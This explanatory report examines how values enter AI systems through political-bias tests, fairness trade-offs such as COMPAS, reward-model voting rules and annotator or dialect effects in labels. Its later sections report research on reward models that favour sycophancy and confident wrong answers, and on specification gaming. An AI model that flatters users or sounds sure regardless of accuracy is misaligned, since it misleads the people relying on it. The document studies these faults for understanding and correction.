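A chatbot might also weigh the evidence and tell everyone that rent control does more harm than good. OpenAI's grader would mark the answer down if the chatbot presented this as its own opinion. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) uses a rubric that rewards such an answer for reaching a real conclusion, partly so that a model can't earn a high score by avoiding a position. A separate score places the answer between a left-wing and a right-wing sample. People who fear that chatbots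 will sway voters have reason to prefer OpenAI's rule on opinions, though those who want a chatbot to help them make up their minds may find that it makes answers evasive.

### What the two tests found

OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors, including o3 (0.138) and GPT-4o (0.107). The company's reference answers, written as examples of objectivity, also scored above zero. The bias was mostly personal opinion, one-sided coverage or escalation, and charged liberal questions provoked more of it than charged conservative ones.

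OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed any sign of political bias. The total includes responses to requests for recipes and spreadsheet formulas, so users can't tell from the figure how often an answer about immigration is biased.

On Anthropic's test, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave even-handed answers to 97% of the pairs, Grok 4 to 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 to 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 94%, GPT-5 to 89% and Llama 4 to 66%. GPT-5 came fifth of six a month after OpenAI had presented it as its least biased model. Both results could be correct because they measure different things. Newer models have since replaced most of these six.

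The comparison also depended on the set-up. Anthropic ran Claude with its system prompt, a set of standing instructions that included the company's ideal political behaviours, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without one. The company acknowledges that system prompts can appreciably affect even-handedness. This difference can't explain the whole ranking, because Gemini came first without a system prompt.

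The name of a measure can also imply a judgement. Anthropic reported that 46% of Opus 4.1's answers acknowledged opposing viewpoints, the highest rate of any model. It reported 35% for Sonnet 4.5, corrected from 28%. In its technical notes, Anthropic calls the same quantity hedging and counts answers rated 4 or 5 on a scale where 5 means so many qualifications that the reader can hardly find a position. Acknowledging "opposing perspectives" sounds like a virtue, but a student who asked for a persuasive speech might well see it as a defect.

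Other definitions of bias could produce yet another ranking. In a LessWrong forum discussion, *does chatgpt really have a strong left wing bias*, one commenter reports that on a test where models agree or disagree with short statements, GPT-5.6 is the furthest left and GPT-4o is among the most moderate. This is thin evidence, and OpenAI's post did not cover GPT-5.6, but it doesn't suggest steady progress towards the centre. OpenAI argues that such multiple-choice tests capture little of everyday use. The commenter also questions whether a model in the exact middle would be neutral or biased towards centrism. Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025) concludes that true neutrality is impossible and describes eight techniques for approximating it.

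### How far graders and people agree

Anthropic had other models regrade a sample of 250 answers from each chatbot. GPT-5 agreed with Sonnet 4.5 on whether a pair was even-handed in 92% of cases, and Opus 4.1 agreed with Sonnet 4.5 in 94%. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed with one another 85% of the time. Anthropic concluded that models were substantially more consistent than people.

High agreement is easier to reach when most pairs fall into one category. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

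κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Kappa was 0.76 for the two Claude models and 0.55 for Sonnet and GPT-5, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. With 92% observed agreement, a kappa of 0.55 implies that chance would have produced about 82%. Anthropic acknowledges the imbalance and recommends the human agreement figure as the better yardstick. By that figure, people who compared two answers disagreed about roughly one pair in seven, so the graders agree with each other on some judgments that people dispute.

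The two graders, Claude and GPT-5, disagreed most about Llama 4. In the appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude*, staff describe checking the conflicting verdicts by hand. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair of answers as even-handed when one only said that the issue was complex and that people held different views, without doing what the user asked. It also accepted pairs in which both answers were helpful but one had deeper arguments and better evidence. Claude rejected these pairs. Both graders had the same written criteria, but Anthropic suggests that they weighted parts of them differently. Llama's 66% therefore reflects both its answers and the choice of the stricter grader.

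Agreement would not have settled the matter either, because graders can share a mistake. *PoliticsBench* (2026) used three judge models that its earlier results had placed at different points on the political spectrum. The judges agreed closely, with kappas from 0.84 to 0.91. They clearly separated a left-leaning, a right-leaning and a balanced sample answer, but they did not place the balanced answer at the centre of the scale.

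Researchers have since reused Anthropic's materials. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) applied the 1,350 pairs to newly trained models, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the grader. Amayuelas and colleagues kept the grading procedure but wrote their own prompts to test 11 models on 14 topics in 16 languages. They compared three judges on 2,419 pairs. Google's Gemini 3 Flash rated 85.9% of the pairs even-handed and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini rated 97.2% even-handed, but agreement between the two was low (kappa = 0.28). They rejected the third judge, Cohere's Command-A, partly because it favoured its own answers.

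Most of the gap between Gemini and GPT-5.4-mini came from 258 pairs in which Gemini rated the side in favour of a policy as getting more help and GPT-5.4-mini rated the help as equal. The researchers examined 12 of these pairs and agreed with Gemini in 11. In some, the model answering the user had listed the arguments against a policy, as asked, and then rebutted each one. GPT-5.4-mini apparently counted any substantial text as help, much as GPT-5 had with Llama 4.

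The adapted prompt partly supports both readings. It allows the two answers to differ in content as long as the model helps both sides, but then tells the grader to consider evidence and persuasiveness. A strict grader gives more weight to the second instruction. Twelve cases, checked by the people who wrote the study, are also limited evidence that the other reading is a mistake.

With all three judges, uneven pairs were concentrated on the same topics and mostly favoured the same side. With Gemini as the judge, between 60% and 75% of pairs on gender, immigration and climate change were even-handed, compared with 85.5% overall. When help was uneven, it favoured the side supporting a policy 11.5 times as often as the side opposing it. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 81.2%, slightly below GPT-5.4-mini's 83.7%. The two companies were in the opposite order in Anthropic's results, but those tests used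 larger models and different prompts.

*Poli-Bias* (2026), which tests models on international conflicts, found a similar pattern. Its two judges gave scores at different levels but ranked the models almost identically (correlation 0.93). Here, however, on randomly chosen pairs, two human annotators agreed more with each other (weighted kappa 0.81) than the better judge agreed with them (0.69). A user can therefore put more trust in a ranking, or in a difference between topics, than in a headline score such as "94% even-handed", though even a ranking holds only for the chosen definition of bias.

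### "Human values" as a target

OpenAI and Anthropic at least wrote down what they meant by bias, so others can object to their definitions. Researchers who try to align AI with "human values" often don't define those values. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values from 2016 to 2024, with two annotators reading each. It found that 79% of the papers neither defined nor described values, while 90% treated values as measurable. In 82%, researchers used preferences, typically choices between two responses, as a proxy for values. Only 9% started from principles, and 91% did not specify whose values they meant.

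The finding about definitions is less secure than the one about preferences. Annotators agreed on 75% of their verdicts about whether a paper defined values (kappa 0.22), compared with 86% for preferences versus principles (kappa 0.47). Smart and colleagues also collected papers that cited four influential works, one of them titled *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, so it's hardly surprising that this literature relies on preferences. The 82% may not hold for alignment research in general.

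Smart and colleagues trace the practice to the economic theory of revealed preference, which holds that people's values can be inferred from their choices. They object that this approach treats values as individual, stable and measurable on one scale, and that it leaves out both the setting that gives a value its meaning and the values people hold as members of a community. In the rent-control case, annotators might prefer the answer that agrees with them, and a model trained on their choices would learn to give answers that most annotators agree with instead of treating both sides alike.

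Preferences still have practical advantages. People can often tell which of two answers is better without being able to say why, and a comparison gives the developer usable data at once. Writing a rubric is slower. OpenAI says its political rubric took months of work, and its definition still conflicts with Anthropic's. Leike and colleagues argued in 2018, in a paper that Smart and colleagues quote, that learning from feedback does not commit a developer to any ethical theory, provided there is enough feedback. Burns and colleagues argued in 2023 that researchers need not solve the philosophy of human values to align a very capable model well enough to avoid catastrophe.

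These are good reasons to collect preferences, but weaker reasons to call the result human values. A method that works with any ethical outlook will reproduce the outlook of whoever supplies the feedback, so the developer makes the value judgement when recruiting annotators and writing their instructions. A hospital or an employer also needs a score to reflect a much higher standard than avoiding catastrophe. Smart and colleagues recommend drawing on anthropology and psychology for a richer account of values, but this is more a direction for research than a procedure a developer could use now to grade an answer.

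Developers would help users by describing their target more modestly. When Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used human feedback to train GPT-3 in 2022, they wrote that their procedure aligned it to the stated preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their labelers and researchers, rather than to any broader notion of human values. A user who reads that sentence knows whose choices to ask about, though not what the labelers' choices expressed.

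## How the training objective weighs errors and disagreement

A developer who has settled on a target still has to decide how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose a social network trains a classifier to estimate the probability p that a post is abusive, and removes the posts it flags. The network can make a false alarm by removing a harmless post, or a miss by leaving an abusive one up. Call the costs of these errors C_FP and C_FN, after the statistical terms "false positive" and "false negative". If correct decisions cost nothing, removing a post has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and leaving it up has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Removal is therefore cheaper when

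p > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN).

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives a rule for setting the decision threshold according to how bad each kind of error is. Treating a miss as four times as bad as a false alarm gives a threshold of 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 0.2. Treating a false alarm as four times as bad as a miss gives 0.8. The usual default of 0.5 treats the two errors as equally bad.

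In an invented batch of 1,000 posts, the classifier gives 400 posts a 0.05 probability of being abusive, 300 posts 0.3, 200 posts 0.6 and 100 posts 0.9. If these probabilities are accurate, 320 of the posts are abusive.

| Threshold | False alarms | Misses | All errors | Total cost if a miss counts 4 | Total cost if a false alarm counts 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 300 | 20 | 320 | 380 | 1,220 |
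| 0.5 | 90 | 110 | 200 | 530 | 470 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 230 | 240 | 930 | 270 |

The classifier is the same in every row. A developer who reported only accuracy would choose 0.5, which is wrong on either view of the costs.

As long as the developer supplies plain probabilities, the network can set the threshold itself. That becomes harder if the developer weights errors during training, for example by counting every missed abusive post four times in the objective. The model will then tend to output 0.5 for a post whose real probability of being abusive is 0.2, because 4 × 0.2 equals 1 × 0.8. A moderator who doesn't know about the weighting will read 0.5 as an even chance. If the network then applies its own threshold of 0.2 to these scores, it gives misses extra weight a second time and removes any post with more than a 6% chance of being abusive.

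The rule also fails if the probabilities are wrong. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined hate-speech classifiers trained only on the majority label for each post. The results suggest that these classifiers are overconfident on posts that divided the annotators, so a doubtful post could cross even a high threshold. The evidence comes from one dataset and one family of models, and some of the 2–1 splits among annotators may have occurred only because one of them misread the post.

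### COMPAS and the conflict between fairness measures

The two kinds of error often harm different people. When a court uses COMPAS to decide whom to release before trial, a false alarm can keep a harmless defendant in jail, and a miss can lead to a new victim. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the data behind the 2016 dispute, which cover defendants scored in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. ProPublica treated a score of 5 or more out of 10 as a flag, and a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

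The first two columns below come from its counts. The last two are hypothetical and show what would happen if the tool matched its results for black defendants on two measures at a time.

| | Black defendants | White defendants | White, same reliability of flags and same miss rate | White, same miss and false-alarm rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share who reoffended | 51% | 39% | 39% | 39% |
| Share of flagged defendants who reoffended | 63% | 59% | 63% | 51% |
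| Share of reoffenders whom the tool missed | 28% | 48% | 28% | 28% |
| Share of non-reoffenders whom it flagged | 45% | 23% | 27% | 45% |

ProPublica objected to the gap in the bottom row. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a flag meant much the same for both groups, as the second row shows. The hypothetical columns show why no adjustment could have satisfied both sides. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gave the equation that connects the four rows:

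false-alarm rate = [b ÷ (1 − b)] × [(1 − v) ÷ v] × (1 − miss rate),

where b is the base rate (the share of the group who reoffend) and v is the share of flagged people who reoffend. If two groups have the same v and the same miss rate but different base rates, their false-alarm rates have to differ. In a group with more reoffenders, the tool makes more correct flags. If the same proportion of flags are wrong, it also makes more wrong ones, and these fall on a smaller number of people who would not have reoffended.

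Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves, without any threshold. They set three requirements. A given score must mean the same probability of reoffending in every group, reoffenders must have the same average score in every group, and so must non-reoffenders. All three can hold only if the tool predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates, and they can hold approximately only if one of these is approximately true. The proof applies to human judges as well as software.

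According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), a mistake in building the dataset inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake affects the second row of the table but barely changes the two error rates. The base rates also count arrests, so they may partly reflect how the police treat each group. The mathematical conflict remains as long as the recorded rates differ, but the case for accepting unequal false alarms would be weaker if actual crime rates differed less.

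A court could make the error rates more equal by flagging white defendants at lower scores than black defendants, but it would then treat people with the same estimated risk differently because of their race. If it used one threshold for everyone, it would accept the unequal error rates. Which is worse depends partly on what happens to people who are flagged. Chouldechova notes that some tools direct high-risk people to support, in which case a false alarm gives someone help they didn't need.

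She also cites estimates that a miss costs from 2.6 to more than 15 times as much as a false alarm. The threshold formula turns those ratios into thresholds of 0.28 and about 0.06. At the lower threshold, a judge would have to treat nearly everyone as high risk, since 31% of the defendants whom COMPAS rated low reoffended in ProPublica's data. Few people would accept that policy, so the higher estimates may leave out much of the harm jail does to defendants.

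Even a badly designed score can easily satisfy the measure that Northpointe's defenders relied on. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) describes a hypothetical lender in a city where black and white applicants from the same zip code default equally often, but more black applicants live in zip codes with high default rates. If the lender scores people by zip code alone, a given score corresponds to the same risk of default for both groups. But the lender will still turn away many black applicants whose own records would have shown they could repay.

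### How a reward model learns from choices

COMPAS at least has a recorded outcome to predict. A reward model has only people's choices between pairs of responses, and most developers turn these into scores with a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each response has a score r, and that

probability of choosing A over B = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−t)).

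If the two scores are equal, the probability is 50%. If A's score is higher by 1, it is 73%, and if it is higher by 3, it is 95%. Training adjusts the model to make the total of the following loss over all comparisons as small as possible:

loss = log(1 + e^(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected)))).

A pair of responses adds 0.05 to the total loss if the chosen response scores 3 points higher than the rejected one, and 3.05 if it scores 3 points lower. The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change it. A user therefore can't tell from a score of 7 whether a response is good, and can only compare it with the scores of other responses to the same request.

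The formula treats disagreement among annotators as noise around one shared scale. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives an example of the harm this assumption can do. A company's chatbot helps high-school students apply to college, and the company asks its customers which responses they prefer. Most customers come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. A poorer student may need that information to afford college.

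To see what training does, suppose response A leaves the grant out and response B explains it. Of the annotators, 60% value A at 0.6 and B at 0.5, and the other 40% value A at 0.1 and B at 0.9. Each annotator chooses the response they value more, so A wins 60% of the comparisons. If g is A's lead over B in score, the average loss is

−0.6 log σ(g) − 0.4 log(1 − σ(g)).

This is smallest when σ(g) = 0.6, which makes g equal to log(0.6 ÷ 0.4) = log 1.5, or about 0.41. The reward model therefore ranks A higher, even though A's average value is 0.40 and B's is 0.66. The majority would have lost 0.1 by getting B instead of A, while the minority loses 0.8 by getting A instead of B, but the annotators' choices don't show either amount.

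Training a chatbot on these scores can make it give the slightly higher-scoring answer almost every time. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) analyses an idealised case in which training multiplies the odds of giving A instead of B by e^(βg), where g is A's lead in score and β sets how strongly training favours high scores over staying close to the original model. If the original chatbot gave A and B equally often, the trained one will give A 60% of the time when β is 1. When β is 10, it will give A 98% of the time, so students will hardly ever hear about the grant.

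### A voting rule inside the loss

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that this way of combining preferences matches the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule. A response's Borda count is the average probability that an annotator prefers it to another response from the pool. With unlimited comparisons and a model flexible enough to give any response any score, training ranks responses in order of their Borda counts. Real reward models meet neither condition, so they follow the rule only approximately.

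The Borda count matches the majority's choice when there are two responses, but may not when there are three. Suppose 55% of annotators rank three responses X, Y, Z, and 45% rank them Y, Z, X. A majority prefers X to each of the others. But X wins 55% of its comparisons, while Y wins 45% against X and 100% against Z, an average of 72.5%, so the reward model ranks Y first.

Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring responses that few people object to over those with narrower but stronger support. Some readers will think this suits a chatbot for the general public, although critics complain that it rewards blandness. The result can also depend on which responses the chatbot happened to produce. If it had never produced Z, X would have come first, even though every annotator prefers Y to Z. Halpern and colleagues discuss a related problem, in which the number of paraphrases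 of an answer in the pool can change the ranking.

Many developers collect several votes on each pair and keep only the majority's choice. This replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head contests they win. In the example, X would then come first, whereas Y wins if the developer keeps the full 55–45 split. To understand how a company handled disagreement, users would need to know whether it kept the full split or only the majority's choice, and who the annotators were.

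*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that direct preference optimisation, which trains the chatbot on the comparisons without a separate reward model, combines people's preferences in the same way. But a developer can change the voting rule by changing the weights in the Bradley-Terry loss. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), Hollender and Kraiczy showed that different weights can make the model respect unanimous preferences and consistent majorities. In the Pell Grant example, the reweighted loss would still favour the majority.

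Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a reward model trained by ordinary regression on numerical ratings would instead learn average values, and would rank B first. But averaging assumes that one person's 0.9 means the same as another's, and it gives the most influence to people with extreme preferences, which they warn could be dangerous. They also prove that the two approaches agree when disagreement is spread in the same way around every response. The approaches can differ on responses like B, which matter far more to some people than to others. No method can always recover the average values from comparisons alone, however many it has.

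### Predicting a range of scores

The remedy that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose is distributional preference learning, in which the model predicts a range of possible scores for each response. In one version, it outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and the probability of choosing A over B becomes

Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) ÷ √(s(A)² + s(B)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In another version, the model assigns a probability to each of several fixed score levels. A wide range should warn the developer that something missing from the data, such as an annotator's income, affects how people judge the response.

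The researchers tested this on an Anthropic dataset in which annotators had judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. The training data did not show which standard applied to which comparison. The researchers then had each model score a safe and a harmful answer to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the helpfulness half scored the harmful answer higher 52.4% of the time. One trained on the harmlessness half did so 3.7% of the time, but it predicted which answers people found helpful no better than chance. A model trained on both halves scored the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time.

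Predicting a range did not help by itself. When the researchers ranked answers by their mean score, the version with fixed levels preferred the harmful answer 32.1% of the time, more often than the ordinary model. The rate fell to 13.4% when they ranked each answer by a score near the bottom of its range, and this version predicted helpfulness just as well as before (66.2%, against 68.2% for the ordinary model). Ranking by the low score is also a value judgment, because it comes close to letting the least favourable standard or group of annotators veto an answer. In the Pell Grant example, it would favour B, whose lowest value is 0.5 compared with 0.1 for A, provided the model had learned those values.

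A reward model that predicts a mean and a standard deviation for each response's score might not learn how much people disagree from comparisons alone. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the predicted choices unchanged, so the data can't determine how large the disagreement is. An ordinary reward model captures even less about disagreement, because it gives two responses the same small gap in score whether everyone finds them nearly equal or two camps disagree strongly.

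Fang and colleagues prove that two extra labels per response are enough to fix the scale under their model's assumptions. The labels record whether the response clears a low bar and whether it clears a high one. Existing datasets seldom include these labels, so the researchers produced them with other reward models and LLM judges, which brings those models' standards into the scores. The bell-shaped curve is also an assumption. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) found that annotators in datasets with repeated human judgements often fell into clusters or opposed camps, which a curve with one peak can't represent.

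### Values nobody chose

The values described so far came from someone's decision about error weights, voting rules or risk, even if that person didn't think of it as a choice of values. Training can also produce priorities that no one on the team wanted. In specification gaming, a system satisfies the literal objective in a way its developers did not intend. One skin-lesion classifier learned to use rulers as a sign of malignancy because the malignant lesions in its training photographs more often had a ruler beside them.

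This can happen twice with a reward model. It may learn to reward a feature that merely accompanies good answers, as length accompanied politeness in the earlier example, and the chatbot may then produce more of that feature. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) looked for such features in five openly available reward models, four of them recent and near the top of a public ranking.

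To test the effect of length, the researchers compared each correct solution to a school mathematics problem with an incorrect one, then repeated the comparison after a language model had padded the correct solution from about 170 words to almost 480. For sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy, they took questions that the reward model got right and had the user say they believed a wrong answer. For overconfidence, they put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer.

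| Reward model | Prefers correct solution, concise | Prefers correct solution, padded | Sides with user's wrong answer | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 63.3% | 9.4 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 43.1% | 30.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.7% | 23.1 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 58.3% | 22.6 |
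| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 30.8% | 27.1 |

The older model did no better than chance on concise solutions, so its 83.7% on padded ones probably reflects a preference for length more than skill at mathematics. The four newer models had the opposite fault, after their developers curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers. Fein and colleagues conclude that such curation can go too far. AllenAI's model, for example, preferred a wrong solution to a padded correct one 43.8% of the time. Presumably none of the developers decided that brevity should matter more than correctness. As with the machine-translated health rubric, knowing the developers' reasons would not have alerted users to this effect.

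On a broader set of requests, the newer models' scores still tended to rise with length, so the models can't safely be said to penalize long answers in general. Some of that rise is probably legitimate, since longer answers often contain more information, as *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, acknowledges.

In 19 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, the reward models usually scored an answer stated without doubt above a hedged one even when both were wrong. Penalizing hedging would be reasonable if it happened only when the model could identify the answer as right. A chatbot trained on these scores would learn to sound sure whether or not it was right, and in the health example it might state a wrong dose with complete confidence.

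These tests used questions with known correct answers because the researchers couldn't otherwise have distinguished a bias from a defensible preference. The results are weaker evidence about essays or personal advice, where agreeing with the user might sometimes be the better response. The reward models are also fairly small, and the largest AI companies may use better ones.

Fein and colleagues reduced some of the biases without retraining. They found a direction in the model's internal activations that distinguished padded from concise answers, and removed it. AllenAI's model then preferred the padded correct solution 75.5% of the time, up from 56.2%. A similar correction brought the hedging penalty close to zero in most of the models. Sycophancy was harder to correct, because removing the direction for agreement also made the models less likely to agree with users who were right.

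Correcting one bias can also strengthen another. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that a fix for one feature may push the chatbot towards a different way of earning high scores. It cites an experiment in which a chatbot trained to exploit only one bias, either length or sycophancy, also came to show more of the other. A company that advertises a reward model as corrected for length should therefore test it again for sycophancy.

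## What preference labels record, and whose

The developer decides whom to recruit to compare pairs of responses, what to ask them, which responses to show them and what to do when they disagree. The table shows how much these choices vary across five of the seven datasets in *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026).

| Dataset | Who chooses | Between what | What counts as a preference |
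|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Visitors to a public website | Two chatbots' answers to the visitor's own request | A vote |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | Crowd workers | Varied answers sampled from language models | The worker's choice |
| PRISM | Participants asked to start conversations about values | Answers from 21 language models | The top-ranked answer against the bottom-ranked one |
| Community Alignment | Participants with the same instruction as in PRISM | Four answers from one model, prompted to show "diverse values" | The participant's choice |
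| Reddit | Readers of the forum site | Comments that people wrote | At least 10 upvotes, and twice as many as the other comment |

Some labels involve no human choice. According to *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025), RewardBench, a common test of reward models, includes pairs in which the "chosen" response is the one from the stronger language model.

Whom a developer recruits matters even within one country. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) presents Re3Culture, a dataset of value judgements from more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. On a standard values questionnaire, groups of different age, gender, region or ethnicity within a culture differed by 0.306 on average, not much less than the 0.354 between cultures. A developer who recruited only young Koreans would miss much of the variation within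 South Korea.

The instructions given to annotators also affect what a label records. Yao and colleagues asked the same participants to answer once for themselves and once according to what they thought their community expected, and the two sets of answers differed. An instruction such as "choose the better response" leaves each annotator to decide which of these to report, and the label doesn't record that decision.

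### African American English and toxicity scores

Researchers first studied these effects closely in toxicity classifiers. In 2019, Perspective, a free scoring tool from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6%. "I saw his ass yesterday", which speakers of African American English understand as harmless, scored 95%. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) reported these scores and looked for the cause in two widely used sets of tweets that crowd workers had labelled.

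In one set of labelled tweets, the more a tweet's vocabulary resembled African American English, the more likely workers were to label it offensive (correlation 0.42). Among tweets that workers had not labelled offensive, a classifier trained on these labels flagged 46.3% of those in African American English and 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. The classifier therefore exaggerated a bias already in the labels. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reports that Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber found a similar bias with all five Twitter datasets they tested.

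Sap and colleagues then varied the instructions. They asked separate groups of workers whether each of 1,351 tweets could offend anyone, counting "no" as 0, "maybe" as 0.5 and "yes" as 1. Tweets in African American English averaged 0.55 under ordinary instructions and 0.44 when the instructions named the dialect or asked workers to consider the writer's likely race. The lower figure isn't necessarily the right one, because 75% of the workers were white and some may have been trying not to look prejudiced. A developer could defend either set of instructions, but the choice affects whose posts a platform removes.

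Ratings also varied with the annotators' own beliefs. For *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), 641 Americans rated the same 15 posts and answered questions about their views. Those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to rate anti-Black posts as less racist (correlation −0.57), and more conservative annotators tended to find African American English more offensive. For anti-Black posts, Perspective's scores were closer to the ratings of people who scored high on the racist-beliefs scale. These are associations among volunteers on a crowd-work site, but they show that labels from two equally careful groups of annotators could produce quite different classifiers.

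Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as Perspective's last day and offers users no help in moving to another tool. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Jigsaw published more about its tool than most companies do, including its own tests for bias, but it did not document who the annotators were or how they worked. Researchers could therefore measure the excess flagging of African American English but could not tell whether it came from the annotators, their instructions or the selection of texts.

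Hartmann and colleagues also found that Jigsaw defined toxicity differently for the public and for annotators. Under the public definition, a toxic comment had to be rude or unreasonable and also likely to make people leave a discussion. Annotators could label a comment toxic if it met either condition. A newspaper that relied on the public definition would have hidden more comments than it meant to.

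The replacements differ in who defines what is harmful. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on data that Jigsaw released, so it reflects Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. OpenAI's moderation service has thirteen fixed categories. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma take a written policy as input along with each text, so whoever writes the policy defines what is harmful. Users can then make a decision that Jigsaw used to make for them, although how the model applies the policy still depends on its training.

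Dialect can affect reward models as well. Mire and colleagues tested 17 of them on RewardBench and on a version that software had translated into African American Language (their preferred term). Accuracy fell by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 models. In one example, which asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, the reward model scored a refusal above the answer "1234" when the text was in mainstream English, but scored "1234" above the refusal when the text was in the translated dialect.

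All 17 models also gave higher scores to mainstream versions of the same text. This may partly reflect a penalty for awkward translation, since dialect speakers in an earlier study rated the naturalness of such translations at only 3 out of 5. On 2,365 pairs that people had written or translated, six models scored mainstream English higher, nine scored African American Language higher and two showed no significant difference. However, those texts had no prompt, which is unusual input for a reward model. The evidence that reward models generally score the dialect lower is therefore mixed. Mire and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy only on machine translations, so it might be smaller on natural text.

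### Reading preferences out of the data

Mire and colleagues note that developers publish little about who annotated most preference datasets. Movva and colleagues examine the labels themselves and separate measurable preferences (the ways the paired responses differ) from expressed preferences (the differences that predict people's choices). If both responses in every pair are equally polite, the dataset can't show whether annotators value politeness, no matter how many annotators there are.

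The researchers find the differences with a sparse autoencoder, which is a small neural network that rewrites a long list of numbers as a few active features. They first use an embedding model to turn each response into 1,536 numbers that represent its content. Subtracting one response's numbers from the other's gives

e_Δ = e_A − e_B.

This list describes how A differs from B, but none of the numbers means much by itself. The autoencoder converts e_Δ into 32 new numbers, of which about four are non-zero for a typical pair, and then approximately rebuilds e_Δ from them. Because so few are non-zero, the new numbers tend to represent differences that recur across many pairs, such as emoji use. A positive value means that A has more of the feature, and a negative value means that B does.

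The features are still unnamed, so for each one GPT-5 reads five pairs with large values and writes a short description. A second model then uses the description to judge 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep the feature only if these judgments correlate significantly with the feature's values. About 20 of the 32 features passed in a typical dataset. The average correlation was only 0.33, so the descriptions are rough, and Movva and colleagues advise reading examples before relying on them. Researchers also apply sparse autoencoders to the internal activations of reward models, but this method needs only the text of the responses.

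The second step brings in the annotators' choices. For each feature, the researchers fit

probability of choosing A = σ(α + βz + γℓ),

where z is the value of the feature, ℓ is the difference in word count and σ is the same S-shaped function as in the Bradley-Terry formula. The weight β shows how strongly the feature predicts the choice between responses of equal length. The researchers convert it into a change in win rate, in percentage points. A feature that predicts choices need not have caused them, though a reward model can learn to reward it either way.

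With about four active features per pair, the method achieved on average 67% of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing. The proportion ranged from 93% on LMArena to 30% on HH-RLHF, so the features for HH-RLHF leave out most of what a reward model could learn from that dataset. Some Community Alignment annotators had written down their reasons, 60.4% of which matched at least one active feature, compared with 33.3% for features picked at random. Movva and colleagues excluded questions with objectively correct answers and non-English text.

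### What seven datasets measure and reward

PRISM and Community Alignment gave participants the same instruction but measured different things. PRISM's answers came from many models and often differed in tone or in whether the model would discuss abortion or religion at all. Community Alignment's answers were more alike in style but differed in content, such as how much they stressed social justice or the environment. A developer who wants to know how people weigh environmental concerns would therefore learn more from Community Alignment. The two datasets probably differ because of how their developers generated the answers, rather than because of who participated.

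In most of the datasets, people preferred direct answers and structured formatting. Most other preferences were specific to one dataset.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF | Helps with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14 |
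| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects the question | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 |
| PRISM | Won't give a personal opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

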